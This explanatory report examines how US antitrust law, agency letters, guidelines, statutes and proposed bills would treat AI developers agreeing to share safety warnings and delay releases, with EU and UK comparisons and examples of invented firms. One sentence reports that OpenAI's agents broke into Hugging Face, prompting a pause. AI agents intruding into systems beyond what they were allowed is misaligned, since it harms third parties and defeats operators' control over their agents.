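Only Congress can change the Sherman Act, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) choose which agreements to challenge. They can announce their choice in advance, either in a letter about one plan or in general guidelines. Neither the letter nor the guidelines would stop a state or a subscriber to an AI service from suing the developers.

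### How to ask the Justice Department

A business review letter is the Justice Department's written answer to companies that ask whether it would challenge something they plan to do. Under the long-standing text of the Justice Department's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, a request goes through five steps:

1. The companies write to the head of the Antitrust Division. They can ask only about conduct they are still proposing, and the answer covers only the companies that joined in the request.
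2. They disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of the documents that would put the plan into effect and an account of any oral understandings.
3. The Division can demand more documents, make its own inquiries, or refuse to consider the request at all.
4. It answers in writing. It can state whether it now intends to sue, decline to take a position, or respond in some other way. The companies may not rely on anything an official tells them orally.
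5. It makes the request and its answer public at once, and the supporting information within 30 days. The companies can ask it to hold some of this back for a time if they show that publication would hurt them, for instance with competitors.

The rule sets no deadline, but the Justice Department's *What Is A Business Review?* gives a target of 60 to 90 days for joint ventures and information exchanges, provided the companies hand over specified material at the start. For a joint venture, that material includes the names of the ten largest customers, two years of each participant's plans for the products concerned, and any documents that discuss whether the venture is legal.

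Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep the documents and use them "for all governmental purposes." Developers that asked about a testing agreement and then withdrew the request would still have given the government detailed information about their plans.

### What a favorable letter is worth

In a favorable letter, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division states only what it intends as of that date. In August 2026, the Department withdrew a letter it had written in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. The firm had since moved into corporate consulting, which the letter did not cover, and together with one competitor had come to control more than 90% of their market. A letter to AI developers could go out of date much sooner, because their products and market shares change quickly.

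Courts, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't have to follow the Division's view. A subscriber could sue the day after the Division issues a favorable letter and use the published request as proof of the agreement.

When the Justice Department states in a letter that it does not intend to act against companies, the letter protects them most strongly from criminal charges. The department says it has never prosecuted companies after sending such a letter, as long as they had disclosed everything. Singh, who called for government oversight of Project Glasswing, also thinks a letter makes any later enforcement action much less likely.

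### How FTC advisory opinions differ

The FTC answers similar questions in advisory opinions. Its commissioners reply if a question is new and substantial or of significant public interest, and they leave most others to the staff, whose opinions don't bind the commissioners. An opinion from the commissioners gives firmer protection than a business review letter in one respect, because even if they revoke it, they promise not to pursue a company for what it did in good faith before then, as long as it disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told to.

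The FTC normally turns down hypothetical questions, questions about conduct that a government agency is already investigating, and questions it could answer only after an extensive inquiry. It might decide that a dispute about how much testing a frontier model needs would require such an inquiry. An FTC opinion also does not prevent the Justice Department from prosecuting. Developers planning a joint delay would therefore probably want the Justice Department's answer first.

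### The restart of 2026 and the pandemic letters

The Justice Department's program had been inactive since 2021. On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, a deputy head of the Antitrust Division, announced its return and invited companies to apply. *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021. The Division usually answered within three to six months, but the firm warns that replies may now take longer because the Division has fewer staff.

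The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has moved much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of getting the information they needed. At the end of that month, five distributors of medical supplies asked whether they could work together, and with the government, to find and deliver protective equipment. The Division cleared the plan on April 4. In July it cleared six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. An archived copy of the Department's *Business Reviews* page also lists an expedited procedure for hurricanes.

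The distributors and drug companies wanted to get more goods to patients, which competition law is supposed to encourage. Developers who wanted to hold back finished models would be asking to limit supply. The Division could still review their request quickly, but it would have far more reason to hesitate.

### Has any AI developer applied?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have asked for a business review letter. A request could still be pending, because the Justice Department's Antitrust Division publishes requests only when it answers them.

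AI companies have publicly sought something much broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means building defenses against competitors. A few weeks earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, was more guarded in April. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as wanting America to lead in AI without companies breaking the rules on information sharing and collaboration.

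A request would go to officials who already suspect the industry's motives, and the companies' lawyers may not want to volunteer documents while *Buist* is pending. But a narrow request would be a better answer than a broad one to the charge that developers are trying to keep out competitors. Officials could read exactly what the developers meant to do. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that existing procedures give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

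### What a request for a testing agreement would have to show

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers, asked the Division about their eight-week agreement. The Justice Department has no checklist for AI testing, but its lists for joint ventures and information exchanges suggest what to include:

- **The market.** Each member's share, the developers outside the agreement, and who could enter within a year or two.
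- **The problem.** Evidence that competition has shortened tests, and that short tests have missed dangers.
- **The terms.** The full contract with the auditor, and the reason a milder version of each term would not work.
- **The information.** A sample of every notice the auditor would send, and the safeguards that keep launch dates and technical secrets from rivals.
- **The effect on customers.** How much later they would get each model, and what they would gain from the extra testing.

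The second item is awkward because Cedar might have to admit that it rushed its last model to prove that the problem is real, and the Division would normally make that admission public. Cedar could ask to delay publication, but someone harmed by the model would eventually have very useful evidence against Cedar.

The Division would probably object to some terms much more than others. It has not published a view on any of them, so the predictions below are based on the court decisions on output restrictions and safety standards.

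| Term | Likely response | A version that is easier to approve |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum wait of eight weeks | Refusal, because it delays even a model that has passed every test | A list of tests, with release allowed as soon as they are complete |
| A shorter wait if an outsider releases first | Refusal, because it depends on competition and not on danger | No such clause, but members can leave on notice |
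| A penalty of $150 million for each week skipped | Strong doubts, because cartels also punish members that sell too much | The auditor announces that a member skipped tests |
| Only three members | Doubts, because outsiders may lose customers to an approved club | Any developer can join, and small ones pay less |
| A shared list of tests | Approval, if independent experts write it | The experts publish their reasons |
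| Anonymous warnings of urgent dangers | Approval | The auditor removes anything about launch plans |

If the members accepted every change in the right-hand column, their agreement would be fairly safe legally, but members might break it. In the earlier example, a developer that skips seven weeks of testing gains $700 million, and an embarrassing announcement may cost it far less. The members could instead send two requests, one for the shared tests and warnings and another for the wait and the penalties. If the authority refused the second request, the first would be unaffected.

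Officials might also decline to weigh safety at all. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh harm to competition against other benefits, and that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably forbids it. But the Justice Department's Antitrust Division doesn't have to sue over every violation. It could leave a testing agreement alone without deciding that it was lawful, although a letter saying only that the Division did not intend to sue would be little use to the developers in court.

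### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, companies could consult the 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* instead of asking the Justice Department or the FTC about a particular plan. The guidelines explained how the two agencies judged joint projects between rivals, and described two kinds they would normally presume lawful. The first was a project whose partners together had no more than 20% of any affected market. The second was joint research, if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do closely similar research. Neither presumption covered agreements that are illegal per se, or those the agencies would challenge without a detailed study of the market.

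The leading frontier developers together almost certainly have more than 20% of their market. A joint project to invent better safety tests might still have met the condition for research, if Meta, SpaceXAI and one other group could do the same work. An agreement to wait eight weeks would probably have met neither condition, because the agencies could have challenged it as an output restriction. Restoring the old text would therefore do more to help developers build tests together than to help them agree on how long to test.

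The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists the agencies' four reasons: the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions; relied partly on withdrawn policies and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes; used outdated methods of analysis; and did not address newer developments such as AI. The agencies offered no replacement. They advised companies to read the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*.

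On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC, both under new leadership, opened an inquiry into which topics, technologies and legal developments new guidelines should cover. They later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). Ferguson blamed the withdrawal of the previous guidelines on "spite and resentment" and complained that it had left millions of businesses without guidance. So he supports clearer rules in general, even though he distrusts the AI companies' request for an exemption.

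### What commenters asked for on AI safety

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, made the most direct request, asking for safe harbors for collaboration on both AI security, such as stopping hackers, and AI safety, such as stopping a model from making things up. It also wants the agencies to update their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. That statement covers information such as internet addresses and signs of an attack, but doesn't fit jailbreaks well.

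A Mercatus Center comment by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, came closer to describing a testing agreement. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott 2026) asked the agencies to protect common testing methods, red-teaming protocols and "safety evaluation baselines," which could well mean a minimum list of tests. But Abbott would not protect naked agreements on output, those that serve no larger joint project, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes his exclusions with approval. An agreement to delay release would therefore qualify only if the delay counted as a necessary part of the testing.

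The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, used AI developers' uncertainty about joint testing as an example of the harm done by the withdrawal. Its remedies are more general. It would restore the 20% threshold, set a higher one of 25% for joint research, and give successful partners two years' grace if they outgrow either. It would also protect data sharing, whatever the companies' market share, on four conditions:

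- An independent third party runs the exchange.
- The data are aggregated or anonymized.
- The exchange leaves out current prices, output and business plans.
- Other companies in the market can take part on equal terms.

The auditor in the eight-week agreement could meet most of these conditions, since it sends warnings without names and doesn't share launch dates, but it would have to let other developers join.

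ITIF mainly wants to restore safe harbors for business generally. Its section on AI deals with pricing software, and it made no specific request about AI safety. It would first bring back an old safe harbor for information sharing, which required the data to be more than three months old and to come from at least five companies. A warning about a new jailbreak would be of little use to a developer three months late, and few companies work at the frontier, so the five-company minimum could be hard to meet.

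The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked for safe harbors for AI evaluations and for information about misuse, but wanted the agencies to remain suspicious of rivals that share their plans for innovation. The firm has a stake in the answer because it invests in startups, which could use the large developers' safety findings and could suffer if those developers coordinated their next products. Its distinction is still sensible, and close to Abbott's.

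The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security reviewed the comments in the summer of 2026. As of early December, they were not known to have replaced the 2000 guidelines.

### Are these routes too slow and too weak?

A Just Security article argues that answers from the antitrust agencies can come too late for urgent safety problems. A researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company the same day, but the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months to answer a company's inquiry. Guidelines apply at once, but they don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The article cites cybersecurity, where the agencies declared in April 2014 that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing threat information. Companies still had enough doubts that Congress passed a law in December 2015 to settle the matter.

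The objection about speed is strong for single warnings but much weaker for a standing agreement. Alder, Birch and Cedar would need only one letter, and the auditor could then send warnings the same day under the procedure the letter covered. They could also wait three to six months for approval of an agreement meant to last 18 months, and negotiating with the auditor would take up some of that time. The request would have to describe both the list of tests and how the experts update it. Otherwise the members might need a new letter every time a model acquired a new ability.

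The harder objection to answer is that the agencies would most readily approve shared tests and warnings, which would probably survive a private lawsuit anyway. Developers most need protection when they agree to delay together, but an agency's letter or guideline would still leave them open to lawsuits from subscribers.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One wanted the agencies to answer requests for letters and opinions promptly, and added that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix an outdated statute. But a third expert had little confidence that today's agencies would perform well. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their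 answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

### What European and British authorities allow

The European Commission gave companies a model for joint standards in its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors. It wrote the relevant part for sustainability standards, such as a joint promise to stop using a polluting material. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition if it meets six conditions:

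1. The process is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that don't want to join have no obligation to comply.
3. Members may bind themselves to the standard, but each stays free to exceed it.
4. They share sensitive information only as far as the standard requires.
5. Companies that join later get access on fair terms.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality or, alternatively, the members have no more than 20% of any affected market.

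The carmakers in the AdBlue case, who limited how well they would clean exhaust, would have failed the third condition. A testing agreement could easily meet it by letting Alder test for 12 weeks and advertise that it does. The sixth condition is the hardest for frontier developers to meet. They are too large to use the 20% alternative, so they would have to show that their standard does not make products significantly more expensive or significantly worse. A list of tests that takes ten days might qualify. If the standard required an eight-week wait, customers would have to use older models in the meantime, and the Commission could treat that as a loss of quality.

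It is also uncertain whether AI testing counts as sustainability. The Commission uses the word to cover human rights, resilient infrastructure and innovation as well as the environment, and its list of examples is open-ended. Developers could argue that preventing a catastrophe protects future generations. But AI safety is not among the listed examples, and the Commission is not known to have applied these conditions to it.

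The *Green Agreements Guidance*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023, covers only environmental agreements, so it does not apply to AI testing, but its treatment of climate change is still instructive. The CMA usually asks whether an environmental agreement benefits a product's buyers enough to make up for any harm to them. For agreements that fight climate change, it counts the benefits to all UK consumers, because climate change affects everyone.

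In the earlier hypothetical case, longer tests left customers $100 million worse off but the public as a whole $1.6 billion better off. If everyone affected lived in the UK, the agreement would fail under the ordinary rule and pass under the climate rule. It would also fail under the European Commission's approach, which counts some benefits to society but requires the customers in the affected market to receive enough of them to make up for their loss. An AI disaster resembles climate change in that many of its victims would never have bought the product. The CMA could make that comparison in new guidance, though a court would not have to accept it.

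Companies can also take a draft environmental agreement to the CMA for informal advice. If they disclose the facts and the CMA raises no concerns, they need not expect a fine, but private parties can still sue.

European and British authorities have more legal room than American ones to permit these agreements. Both the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act exempt agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, so the authorities can explain how they apply an existing exemption. The US Sherman Act has no such exemption. Frontier developers sell the same models in all three markets, and approval from the EU or UK would not protect them from a lawsuit in the United States.

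## What would a statutory safe harbor or a legal duty to test change?

Congress has passed several laws that partly protect certain kinds of cooperation between rivals from antitrust law. These laws could already help developers write tests together and warn one another about some dangers. Only one might cover a joint promise to delay releases, and developers could not use it without the government's help.

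### Joint research and common standards

Congress passed a law to protect joint research in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. It added joint production in 1993, and the law became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). The act is a safe harbor and not an antitrust exemption, because members of a joint venture can still lose a lawsuit. As Felstead explains, it improves their position in three ways:

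- A court must apply the rule of reason, under federal law and similar state laws, and cannot condemn the venture per se.
- If the members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of three times as much.
- Members that win a damages case may recover their attorneys' fees, though only if the plaintiff's case was frivolous or unreasonable.

Members have 90 days from signing to notify the Justice Department and the FTC of who they are and what the venture is for. The agencies publish a notice but don't approve or reject the venture, so notifying them is much less work than getting a business review letter. If a qualifying venture cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, notification would cut the possible damages from $300 million to $100 million.

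The act covers experiments, tests of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that developers who design red-teaming methods together or exchange benchmarks would likely qualify. But the act protects companies only when they are making or carrying out a contract, so an informal arrangement between two safety teams might fall outside it.

Congress also excluded several kinds of conduct, including exchanges of price and sales information that the venture doesn't need, agreements to divide up a market, and most limits on members' separate research. Another exclusion covers agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products. A promise to hold back a finished model restricts how a developer provides it. The developers could reply that the delay is only the time their tests take, but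 the breadth of "otherwise involving" makes that argument hard to make. The exclusion doesn't make the delay illegal, but it removes the act's protection, so a court could still apply the per se rule.

A venture that qualifies still has to defend itself on competition grounds. Judges must consider "all relevant factors affecting competition," and those factors probably don't include harm to people who never bought the product.

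In 2004, Congress extended the act to standards development organizations that are open, balance their participants' interests, and offer due process and appeals. The act protects these organizations when they write voluntary standards or check products against them. Felstead wonders whether the mutual auditor in a pausing scheme could qualify. It might, but the extension does not protect the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for misusing the standards body they are planning.

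### Warnings about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the NCRPA by exempting the conduct it covers from antitrust law altogether. Companies may exchange signs of a cyber threat and ways to defend against it, and may help one another prevent or investigate an attack. The exemption applies only to threats to information systems and the data on them. A warning about hackers stealing a model's weights would probably qualify, but a warning that a model can help someone make a biological virus would not. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to make this explicit.

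Congress let the act lapse on October 1, 2025, revived it that November, and then extended it again, to September 30, 2026. In July 2026, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary of a new bill published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, treated cyber threat-sharing as protected under current law. A developer that wanted to rely on the act in December 2026 would first have to check that Congress had renewed it again.

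### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the existing protection most likely to cover a delay. It lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps provide for the national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The president must first find that a condition exists that may directly threaten the national defense or preparations for it. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

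Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies that follow its rules a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic. Much of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Section 708 has no end date.

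The eight-week agreement between the invented developers Alder, Birch and Cedar combines a shared list of tests, urgent warnings and a minimum wait. Existing laws would treat these parts very differently:

| Law | List of tests | Urgent warnings | Eight-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Rule of reason and single damages | The same, if the warnings leave out launch plans | Probably no protection |
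| Its 2004 extension | Protects the standards body but not the developers | No protection | No protection |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No protection | Exemption for cyber threats, if the act is in force | No protection |
| Defense Production Act | Full defense, if the government sponsors the agreement | Full defense, on the same condition | Full defense, on the same condition |

The attorney general's finding could be a serious obstacle to approving the eight-week wait. If a list of tests would catch the same dangers in three weeks, it would be hard to argue that nothing less restrictive would do. The developers would also need a president who regarded untested AI as a threat to national defense and wanted to address it this way.

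### Felstead's two amendments

Felstead proposes to close the biggest gap in the NCRPA with a narrow exception to its ban on output restrictions. It would cover delays that developers can clearly link to reducing a risk and that they agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could limit the exception to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous new capability.

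This would suit coordinated pausing, which begins when a model fails a test. It would suit the eight-week agreement less well, because Alder has to wait even if nobody has found a problem with its model. The developers' protection would also be limited to rule-of-reason review and single damages, so they could still lose an antitrust suit.

Felstead's other proposal is an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modeled on the one for cyber threats. Congress could add it to the 2015 act or pass it separately. It would protect developers that share warnings, but not agreements to wait. Felstead offers both ideas as starting points for discussion and warns that gridlock in Congress could block them. Senators have since introduced a bill that resembles the information-sharing proposal but would also protect delays.

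### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. They presented it mainly as protection against theft. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, described it as a way to defend against Chinese espionage, and the one-page summary lists only sharing information and assistance as things companies could do.

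The bill itself would permit much more, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its first part would exempt exchanges of information and assistance. Its second part would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce certain risks by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. It would therefore cover the timing of releases, and also the joint limits on development that Amodei asked for in September. The risks are:

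- theft, copying or use of AI by hostile countries such as China
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak security that lets outsiders steal or tamper with a model

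Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need to wait for an answer. Unlike a request for a business review letter, the notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn that a delay was planned.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The attorney general could still stop a delay by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The exemption would also apply under most state antitrust laws, avoiding one of the main weaknesses of agency letters and guidelines.

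The bill's exemption might not prevent long lawsuits, though. A company's purpose is a question of fact, so a judge might let plaintiffs read internal emails before deciding whether the exemption applies. The defendants in *Buist* could not use the bill to protect an earlier agreement to slow down because they gave no notice beforehand.

The eight-week agreement would fit the bill's terms reasonably well after some changes. Giving testers time to check whether a model helps with biological weapons is a covered purpose, but a wait that also covers tests for made-up facts might not qualify, because false answers are usually not among the listed risks. It would also help to drop the members' clause on outsiders, which suggests a commercial purpose.

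It is less clear whether Alder, Birch and Cedar could describe a "specific" risk in advance, because they want time to find dangers they don't yet know about. They could name biological weapons and cyberattacks in a single notice covering every new model, but a court might expect evidence about a particular model.

The bill would protect agreements to limit testing as well as agreements to delay release. Developers might have a good reason to limit testing, such as to avoid having a model design a complete pathogen, but the same wording could protect a weak testing standard if the developers persuaded a court that it reduced risk. The bill's explicit ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the part on sharing. An agreement to fix prices would still fail the second part's purpose test, but a joint refusal to let certain customers use a model could count as a limit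 on its use, so a court would have to decide whether safety was really the reason.

### What has happened to the proposals?

The senators first tried to attach their exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13, was narrower than the bill they introduced ten days later. It protected exchanges of information used to coordinate a delay but did not expressly protect the agreement to delay.

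Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. By mid-September Gold was describing it as something they had sought to add, so it may not have survived those negotiations. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. Congress had still not passed the bill on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026) urged it to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

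The separate Banks–Schiff bill has made little visible progress. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) listed it with the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House companion bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no later action in August. In September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone.

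As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have enacted the exemption by either route. Any bill it does not pass will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Law360's *Dem Takeover Points To Reset On College Sports Legislation* reported that Democrats are about to take control of both chambers. The proposal could survive that change because both parties have sponsored it, but supporters would have to reintroduce it.

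*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists supporters of the bill ranging from the Future of Life Institute to the America First Policy Institute. Google is the only frontier developer among them. Google's statement praised sharing threat information and working on standards but didn't mention joint delays.

The Trump administration's "moat-digging" objection, which Law360 reported in October, applies more strongly to the broad exemption AI companies have requested than to the Banks–Schiff bill, which would require companies to name a risk and prove their motives. But the bill has no rule to stop three market leaders from agreeing on a delay without consulting anyone else. The companies' request is not known to have led to a bill.

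### Why most of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption

Almost none of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November wanted Congress to create an antitrust exemption for AI companies that slow down together for safety, although many welcomed agency guidance. One saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" when a standards organization might address safety under existing rules. The same expert conceded that, without an exemption, fear of lawsuits could discourage some useful cooperation. Another doubted that a single statutory exemption for every case would be coherent or good for competition. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance, and thought explicit coordination needed one of them to avoid a slippery slope.

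These objections to a broad waiver are reasonable, but they are less informative about the Banks–Schiff bill, because the Chamber asked about coordination in general, not about a law with notice and burden-of-proof provisions. The Chamber also gave the experts two positions to react to, one of which combined an exemption with guidance. The answers are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether an expert works for a developer or one of its competitors.

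### Obeying a law is not a conspiracy

One expert rejected an exemption and instead wanted rules that apply before a model's release, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives. Under a legal duty to test, each developer would answer to the government and would not need its rivals' consent.

Developers that obey such a law don't violate Section 1, because they have made no agreement. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent controls were illegal price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the city had imposed the controls and the landlords were obeying them. If a law required eight weeks of testing, Alder and Birch would both wait eight weeks without agreeing to. The law would also bind every other developer selling in the country, which would mostly remove the need for a clause on outsiders.

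This protection depends on the government making the decision. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state law made wine merchants follow prices that the producers had chosen. The state neither set the prices nor reviewed whether they were reasonable, and the Court held that the scheme violated the Sherman Act. If a state only enforced a waiting period that the developers had agreed on, its scheme could fail for the same reason. The state would be safer setting the period itself or having officials actively review it. Congress would have more freedom, since it can change the Sherman Act.

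Several federal proposals address AI safety, but none is known to have become law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A bill they introduced in 2025 would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the administration had proposed its own system for vetting models. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, which would reduce the gain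 from undercutting without prescribing any tests.

### What a duty would leave unsolved

A law can require testing without specifying how much is enough. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it sets no minimum length for the testing. California makes large frontier developers follow their own published safety frameworks, which lets each company choose its own tests. Under either law, one developer could finish testing in ten days and another in two months.

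Lawmakers could specify a fixed testing period or a list of tests, but either would have the same weaknesses as in a contract, and Congress would probably be slow to update a list. Regulators would also need inspectors and whistleblowers to find out whether a company had tested the model it was selling.

Penalties must also be large enough to deter developers from skipping tests. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill proposed a fine of at least $1 million a day, so a developer that skipped seven weeks of testing would owe at least $49 million. That is far less than the $700 million it gains by skipping them in the earlier example. A court order to withdraw the model would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

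National law also has limited reach. The US could ban a foreign company from selling an untested model to Americans, but could do little to stop it from using that model at home. Even within the US, a rule about public release would not stop a developer from using an untested model to build the next one.

A duty to test wouldn't by itself permit Alder to warn Birch about a dangerous capability, or require Birch to pause when Alder's model fails. A law could require Alder to report the failure to a regulator, which could then warn the other developers or order them to stop. Without such a rule, developers would still depend on the antitrust protections for sharing information. They also could not legally agree to do no more than the law requires, as BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did with exhaust cleaning.

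## Whom would such agreements serve, and would they hold?

A developer that agrees to test for longer gives up some early sales but faces less pressure from rivals in return. Critics of the 2026 proposals suspect that the companies want this relief more than safer models. The day after Amodei's September essay, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers' plans "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, makes a similar accusation in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), as does the Trump administration with its charge of "moat-digging."

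Gomez has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with these companies and might have to follow rules it didn't write. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few Silicon Valley companies write them and decide how fast everyone moves.

### A comfortable pace

Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of the leading American treatise on antitrust law, argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that competitors who agree on how much to innovate will choose the most profitable amount, which will almost certainly be much less than the public would want.

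He is probably right that they would choose badly, but they could agree on either too little testing or too much. Suppose the first week of testing prevents $900 million of expected harm, the second week half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, while each week of delay costs customers $150 million. Testing is worth its cost through the sixth week. Developers that bear only a fifth of the harm gain $180 million from the first week and $60 million from the third. If a joint delay costs them $60 million a week in profit, they will agree on three weeks, which is too short. But a joint delay might cost them nothing, because customers with no better model available would keep paying for the old ones, and the developers could put off buying new chips. They would then want to delay for as long as outsiders let them.

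These figures are invented, but both mistakes are plausible, which is a good reason not to let the members choose the minimum themselves. Members also have less room to settle into a comfortable pace under a list of tests than under a limit on the rate of progress, because they can still compete to finish first.

The companies' conduct is some evidence against some critics' view that the talk of danger is a pretext. Three days before Amodei asked for a waiver, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause put OpenAI alone at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

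Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. He also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants governments to require of others. This is a fair warning, because an executive who sincerely fears his own product can still choose a pace that suits his company. But a company that tests more than its rivals would make the same request if it cared only about safety.

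### Newcomers and open-weight developers

Testing has fixed costs, which burden small companies more. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not comply with rules written for Anthropic. He compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Miller was writing about government regulation, but a private agreement could raise the same costs.

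The objection that such agreements burden small companies is weaker when an agreement covers only the most capable models. A ten-person start-up can't train one, and a company that can will usually spend far more on computing power than on tests. Shared tests could help a newcomer, which would otherwise have to invent its own.

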